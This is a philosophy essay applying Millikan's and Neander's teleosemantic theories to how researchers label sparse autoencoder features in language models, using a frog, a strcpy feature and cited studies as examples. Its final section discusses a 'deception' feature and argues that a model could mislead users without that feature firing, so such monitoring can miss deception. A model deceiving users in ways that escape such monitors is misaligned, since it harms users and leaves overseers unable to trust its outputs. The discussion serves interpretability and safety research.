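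In Withrington's theory, what a signal represents must both normally cause the signal and be a condition of its benefit. If several conditions meet both requirements, the signal represents the one closest to the final benefit. A frog in Fodor's simplified pond gets nutrients by catching flies, catches flies by catching small moving objects, and catches those by snapping at small moving images on its retina. Each step has its own condition for success. Nutritiousness is closest to the final benefit, but it does not cause the signal. The presence of a fly is next, and Withrington counts it as a cause because a living fly produces the movement that the frog detects. The signal therefore represents a fly.

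The same method works well for a call that marmosets make when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Insects matter to marmosets as a source of protein, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the call means "protein here". Withrington's theory implies that it means "insects here", which is also what the researchers who studied the call say.

The weak point is the claim that a fly causes the signal by being a fly. By Collier's test, being a millipede made no difference to the toad's cells, because another worm-like animal would have set them off just as well. A beetle would also set off the frog's signal. Withrington answers that the explanation should go beyond the object's surface features, because something made the small dark object move, and on the occasions that mattered for selection, that was the fly being alive. Neander needs a reason to stop at those features, and the distality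 principle, which favours causes further out, makes such a reason harder to give. Withrington also accepts that contents about shape may help describe how perception works step by step, so the remaining disagreement with Neander is about which content explains the animal's behaviour.

Other philosophers also look for an answer between the two theories, or reject the demand for a single one. Agar joins the two contents into "small, dark, moving frog food". Martínez treats a natural kind such as the fly as a cluster of properties with an underlying cause, and holds that the detector represents the kind that explains why the visible features occur together. Artiga extends this approach to kinds that have no self-maintaining mechanism holding their properties together. If Bergman is right to accept indeterminacy, there may be no further fact about whether the toad's cells represent a shape or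 an animal.

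## What each view implies for labelling features in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks face a version of the frog problem. They find a unit or a direction in a network's activity that responds to certain inputs, and have to decide what to call it. Millikan and Neander developed their theories for animals and people, and the main studies of feature labelling don't test one theory against the other. Any feature label attributed to either theory is therefore inferred from it.

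### How a feature gets its label

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for each token. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of more specific features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the standard form. If *x* is the list for one token at one layer, the autoencoder computes *a* = σ(*Wx* + *b*) and then reconstructs *x* as *x′* = *Va* + *c*. The list *a* has many more entries than *x*, but σ sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* until *x′* is close to *x*. Each entry of *a* is one feature, and the matching column of *V* is the direction that the feature adds to *x′* when it is active.

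*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses a 34-million-unit autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 of the units are active at a time. One unit responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified this unit, Claude's replies became obsessively focused on the bridge.

Features come without names, so researchers have to label them. To write an input-based label, they usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask another language model what the texts have in common. To write an output-based label, they amplify the feature and see which words become more likely, or calculate from the model's weights which words its direction promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes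 a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition and that promotes the concept of war. Together, these two descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone.

It is tempting to match input-based labels with Neander and output-based labels with Millikan, but neither match is right.

### A risky function call

The C function strcpy copies text into a block of memory without checking whether it fits, so a careless call can let an attacker overwrite other parts of the program. Suppose a feature responds to calls to strcpy, and training kept it because it helped the model predict security warnings in the text that followed. The feature fired at 1,000 calls in the training text. Of these, 700 were real flaws, and in the other 300 the programmer had already checked the length of the text being copied.

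In Neander's theory, the feature represents a call to strcpy, because training favoured it for responding to such calls, safe or unsafe. All 1,000 firings are therefore correct. If we assume for now that the flaws explain why later layers used the feature successfully, then in Millikan's theory it represents a flaw at that place in the code, and 300 of the firings are errors.

An engineer who used the feature as an alarm for flaws would get 300 false alarms whichever theory is true. Neander's theory implies that the feature worked correctly and the engineer misunderstood what it represents, while Millikan's implies that the engineer understood what it represents and the feature was wrong three times in ten.

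Suppose the feature also fires at 50 comments that merely mention strcpy, and that these firings never helped the model predict anything. An input-based label would include the comments, because they activate the feature. Neander's content excludes them, because training did not favour the feature for responding to them. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a similar case. An input-based label for that feature would be "coffee or coffins", which is Fodor's disjunction problem again. If training favoured only the response to coffee, Neander can call the feature's response to coffins an error.

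Output-based labels differ from Millikan's contents in a similar way. Amplifying the strcpy feature might make the words "overflow" and "unsafe" more likely, but on Millikan's view the feature represents the condition that makes this effect useful, just as the frog's signal represents food and not the snap. Arad and colleagues found a feature that activates on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Predicting "school" is useful when the last word was "primary", so Millikan's label, like Neander's, would presumably be "the last word was 'primary'".

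For the strcpy feature, the four ways of choosing a label give different error counts.

| Basis of the label | Label | Errors in 1,050 firings |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever activates the feature | "strcpy, in calls or comments" | 0 |
| Neander's theory | "a call to strcpy" | 50 |
| Millikan's theory | "a flaw here" | 350 |
| Effect on the output | "makes 'overflow' and 'unsafe' more likely" | Does not apply, because the label gives no condition for a firing to be correct |

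Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle in theories of content. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. Under a use principle, it represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Chalmers thinks information principles work well for perception, and that use principles work better for abstract concepts but often leave content indeterminate. Many theories now combine the two, including Millikan's and Neander's. On Neander's view, a feature represents a cause of its activity, but only because responding to that cause was useful. Millikan derives content from successful use, but the feature could not have been useful if it had never coincided with real flaws.

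### How to test the labels

To test Neander's label, researchers would vary the properties of the input separately, as Ewert did with cardboard strips. They could give the model a safe call to strcpy, a custom function with the same flaw but a different name, and an ordinary sentence containing the word "strcpy". If the feature fires at the safe call but not at the renamed function, it is responding to something about the call and not to the flaw. Researchers also have to choose controls that suit the proposed label. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes, a feature for a grammatical contrast should still fire when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

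Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. For features that seemed to respond to reasoning, they inserted a few of the associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the candidate features activated in many of the 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset they tested. They also used a language model to help construct counterexamples.

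On Neander's theory, this is strong evidence that many of these features represent certain words and phrases. The evidence is weaker on Millikan's theory, because a feature could detect reasoning by its typical phrases and still represent reasoning, if reasoning is what made the feature useful to later layers.

To test Millikan's label, researchers would have to find the later parts of the model that use the feature. They could then remove the feature while the model reads ordinary training text, and record where the loss rises. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and training reduces it. If removing the strcpy feature raises the loss mainly near real flaws, that supports the label "a flaw here", though researchers would still have to show that the flaws explain the pattern.

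Liu and Deng (2026) carried out part of this test in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They used the weights of two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, to find features that favour a coherent group of words. They then removed 100 of these features per layer, one at a time, on the text that activated each one most. For each one, they also removed a comparison feature of matched size that was active at the same position but favoured no coherent group. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, removing the coherent feature changed the score of its top word more. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

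This shows that the model's output depends on these features, but not whether they improved its predictions. Only about a quarter of the Gemma-2 features passed the test for favouring a coherent group of output words. Other features may affect which earlier words the next layer attends to. In Millikan's terms, the consumer of such a feature is inside the network, and we would learn little about the feature's content from a list of the output words it favours.

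Strongly amplifying a feature is a poor substitute for removing it while the model processes ordinary text. Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of amplifying features were fragile and depended on the layer, the strength and the context. On Millikan's view, a feature's content depends on what happened when the feature was useful in training, and amplifying it to several times its usual strength may create very different conditions.

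Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, could be useful to the system, or affects what the system does. At the level of information, the strcpy feature represents calls, flaws and warnings alike, and makes no errors. At the level of usefulness, whether it makes errors depends on the task a researcher has in mind, so someone looking for flaws would count its responses to safe calls as errors. At the level of actual use, researchers have to show that the feature affects later processing. Baker and colleagues note that even this may not settle what a state represents, and give the frog's prey detection as an example.

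*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses a related standard, by which an explanation is faithful if the state plays the role in producing the output that the explanation gives it. Millikan and Neander add a historical requirement, so two features with the same role today could have different contents if training kept them for different reasons.

### Input-based and output-based labels compared

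Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on thousands of features from several models, including 4,160 from Gemma-2. To test how well a label predicts a feature's inputs, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first set. To test how well a label predicts a feature's effects, they generated one set of text while amplifying the feature and two more while amplifying other features chosen at random. Another language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

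Input-based labels usually did better on the input test, and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two generally gave the best results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different aspects that combined into a fuller description, for another 23 the output-based label was more general, and for 13 they had no clear relation. We therefore can't reliably infer one label from the other, even when both are accurate.

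Arad and colleagues scored the inputs and outputs of 100 randomly chosen features per layer in two sizes of Gemma-2. Both scores use the 20 words that each feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among these words. The output score measures how much more likely these words become when researchers amplify the feature after a neutral prompt. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

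This pattern suggests that the two theories may suit different layers. Neander's rules cover only the states of perceptual systems, and the early layers, which mostly detect patterns in the input, are the closest thing a language model has to perception. Millikan's theory isn't limited to perception, so it may be more useful for late layers. But the scores measure how closely features match particular words, so they don't show which theory is right about any layer.

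### Labels for networks that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on versions of these models with random weights, some of which kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token). They had a language model label 100 features per autoencoder, then tested whether a language model could use each label to tell which tokens activated the feature.

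In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between trained and random models. Features in later layers depended less on single tokens than features in earlier layers did, but only in the trained models.

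A fully random model has never been trained, so on both theories its features have no functions and therefore no content. A label such as "the word 'bridge'" could still accurately describe what activates one of them. A high score for a label is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents anything in Millikan's or Neander's sense.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Training can give features functions only if it is enough like natural selection. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this process can ground functions. They accept that mutations are random while weight adjustments are directed, but say this difference doesn't matter because natural selection and training both optimise for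 something and so separate normal from abnormal performance.

A more serious difference is that natural selection favours traits because of what they did for ancestors, whereas each training step moves towards weights that the network has not yet had. A feature's first appearance therefore looks more like design than selection, although its survival looks more like selection because later updates tend to preserve features that help prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that first memorised the answers to addition problems, later learned a general method, and then lost the parts that stored the answers. Training seems to have kept the general method because of what it did and removed the parts that no longer helped.

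Millikan already allows that learning can create functions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a theory based only on biological evolution would struggle to explain how language models represent anything. They recommend Shea's view that functions can also come from learning and from design. These arguments make training a plausible source of functions, but they don't show that every feature has a function. Some features may be by-products, like the sound of the heart. Researchers could look for evidence of a function by using saved copies of a model from different stages of training to check whether a feature grew stronger while it was reducing the loss.

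It is also unclear when a feature begins to represent something. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics explains content only in systems that already make organised use of their states. Early in training, the later layers cannot use the strcpy feature in any organised way, and neither Millikan nor Neander specifies exactly how long they must do so before the feature represents something.

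### Whose unit is the feature?

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained separately from the language model. Its encoder produces a list of features and its decoder uses the list to reconstruct the model's activity, so the encoder is a producer and the decoder is a consumer in Millikan's sense. The decoder succeeds when the feature matches the model's activity. In Millikan's theory, an autoencoder unit therefore seems to represent a pattern in that activity, rather than bridges or security flaws. Neander's theory has a similar implication, because training favoured the encoder for responding to the model's activity.

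We can conclude that the content is about bridges or flaws only if we attribute it to the matching direction in the language model and show that the model's own training kept that direction for a reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers use "feature" both for a part inside the model and for the property it represents. It also discusses feature splitting, in which the number of features researchers find depends on how they set up the autoencoder.

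Suppose a larger autoencoder splits the strcpy feature in two. One half fires at 600 calls that copy text typed by a user, 570 of them flawed, and the other fires at the remaining 400 calls, 130 of them flawed. If both halves mean "a flaw here", their error rates are 5 percent and about 68 percent, compared with 30 percent for the original feature. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network, and think that different divisions suit different purposes. That is reasonable for explaining how a network works, but harder to accept in a theory of content, because the error rate would then depend on the researcher's choice of autoencoder as well as on the model. One remedy is to count only directions that later layers treat differently. The split would then not count if those layers handle both kinds of call in the same way, because it would come from the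 autoencoder rather than from a difference in what the model represents.

### Flaws in code or warnings in text

The assumption that flaws explain the strcpy feature's usefulness may be false. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting probable text. This stage does not penalize the model for producing a false sentence if that sentence is the probable one.

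Suppose that warnings followed 600 of the 1,000 calls. Of these, 550 had real flaws and 50 were safe calls that a cautious reviewer had misjudged. The feature improved the model's predictions at all 600 calls, but made them worse at the 150 real flaws that nobody had commented on. "A warning comes next" explains the successes better than "a flaw here". If the feature represents "a warning comes next", it made 400 errors, one at each call that no warning followed.

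Goldstein and Levinstein answer a general version of this worry by arguing that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. For example, a model that has to predict a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics. In the strcpy case, most of the warnings exist because someone noticed a real flaw. But this raises the same problem as the chain of effects in the frog's pond. The flaw led to the warning, and the warning made the feature useful for prediction, so Millikan needs a reason to say that the feature represents the flaw rather than the warning.

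Fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on the quality of its answers, can penalise false answers because they are false. If developers also rewarded the model for finding flaws that really crash a program, the feature's success would depend on those flaws, whether or not anyone had written a warning. Neander's label would not need to change, because the feature would still respond to the same calls.

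Neander's theory avoids the problem in this example only because a function call is text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, might represent either the bridge or the words and pictures that depict it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that causal chains can run from objects through text to a model's activity, as when cats cause people to write about cats. Chalmers calls the question of whether language models represent words or the world "tricky", but thinks they can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

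### A feature labelled "deception"

Safety researchers hope to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false, which excludes jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. Suppose a feature fires when a text describes one person deceiving another, and researchers label it "deception".

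In Neander's theory, the label "deception" is correct if training favoured the feature for responding to deception. Researchers would have to rule out that it responds only to words like "lie" and "secretly". If it does, the feature represents those words, and it is correct when it fires on an honest person's statement "I never lie".

In Millikan's theory, the label could be correct even if the feature responds only to such words. That depends on whether deception in the text explains why using the feature helped later layers, for example by helping them predict that a character's story will be exposed as false. If it does, the feature is in error when it fires at the honest person.

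Neither reading implies that the model is deceiving its user. A "deception" feature could be active in a model that is honestly summarising a spy novel. The feature would represent the model's own deception only if training had favoured it for responding to that deception, or if the deception explained why later layers benefited from using the feature. Both conditions also assume that the model can have intentions, which is controversial.

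Even if the "deception" feature is correctly labelled, monitoring it would not be a reliable way to detect deception. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, and the same seems possible for deception. A model could mislead its user without representing that it was doing so, and monitoring the feature would not detect this.
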